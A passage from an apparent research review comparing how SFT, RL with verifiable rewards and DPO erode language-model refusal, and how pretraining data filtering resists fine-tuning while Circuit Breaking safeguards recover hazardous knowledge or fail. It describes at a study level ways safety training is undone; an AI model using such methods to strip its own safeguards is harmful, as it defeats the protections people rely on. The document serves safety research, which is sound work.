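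The mechanism is unclear. DPO changed the parameters of both versions by almost exactly the same amount, and measurements along the refusal direction did not clearly differ between them.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The training method matters as well as the data. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and rewards the correct ones. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after such training. The share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after RL and rose by 24.8 percentage points after SFT.

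They also give a theoretical reason. RL of this kind usually penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point. The ideal result is to reweight the ways the model might respond:

new probability of a response path = old probability × exp(success rate / β) / Z

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If success on the rewarded task is unrelated to safety, the reweighting leaves average safety unchanged.

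The averages exaggerate the contrast. Three of the six RL models started from base models, which had little or no safety training to lose, while both SFT models started from a finished assistant. Only three of the models started from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and so allow a comparison from the same starting point. On 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, the results were:

| Model | Harmful responses |
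|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 9.9% |
| After RL on mathematics | 15.7% |
| After SFT, OpenThinker | 27.5% |
| After SFT, s1.1 | 50.3% |

RL still did some damage, though less than SFT. On the four smaller test sets, the RL model's rate stayed within about 3 points of the original model's. The SFT models also learned from different data, which other teams had prepared, so part of the remaining difference may come from the data rather than the method.

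Lu and colleagues' RL experiments are less reassuring. They trained their web and safety versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but the web version's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety version's by 6.1. In a second arithmetic task, the rates fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. RL with verifiable rewards can therefore reduce refusal considerably, and the size of the reduction depends partly on the data used at the end of pretraining.

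The theory does not rule this out, because it describes the best possible set of responses as if training could adjust the response to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for arithmetic and for harmful requests, so changing how it handles one can change how it handles the other. Cho and colleagues also used larger models than Lu and colleagues, with 7 and 32 billion parameters rather than 1 billion, and counted harmful responses rather than refusals. Applying Cho and colleagues' RL recipe to assistants from several families, and measuring both outcomes, would show which difference matters.

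### Knowledge that was never there

Further training affects hazardous knowledge differently from refusal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The strictest filter dropped all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. For the final 50 billion tokens, a milder filter used a classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

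They tested the models on the biology part of WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never shows the options together and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each one. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no clear loss of general knowledge or reasoning.

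The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text from the filtered-out field. The researchers report that earlier safeguards added in post-training had typically failed within several hundred steps.

The comparison under benign fine-tuning is more relevant to differences between families. O'Brien and colleagues also took the unfiltered model and applied Circuit Breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous topics. At first it worked about as well as filtering. After training on ordinary Wikipedia text, the Circuit Breaking model's scores on hazardous knowledge quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The Circuit Breaking model must have still had that knowledge, because Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects couldn't have taught it.

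A filtered model can still use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. They also tried adding deliberately false documents about the subject, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

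The experiment used base models without instruction tuning, so it did not test refusal. Filtering would probably protect refusal much less. Fine-tuning on school mathematics can't teach a model to pick a lock if its pretraining data never explained how locks work, because the new data doesn't contain those facts either. But it can make the model more likely to help, because every harmless question with a helpful answer is an example of helping. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this inside Llama 3 8B. After benign fine-tuning, its activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but they had shifted towards compliance. The model could apparently still detect harm but was more likely to answer.

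Maini and colleagues also found that training only on the safest documents did not make refusal more durable. Filtering therefore works best for harms that depend on specialized facts.

Because the two kinds of safety respond differently to further training, investigators can use it to trace gaps in hazardous knowledge. If one family scores much lower than another on WMDP, an investigator could train the weaker model on text unrelated to biology and test it again. The version of WMDP that hides the answer options is better for this, since fine-tuning can also change how well a model handles multiple-choice questions. If the score rises sharply, the model had learned the facts in pretraining and post-training had hidden them. If it stays low, the facts were probably missing from the pretraining data.
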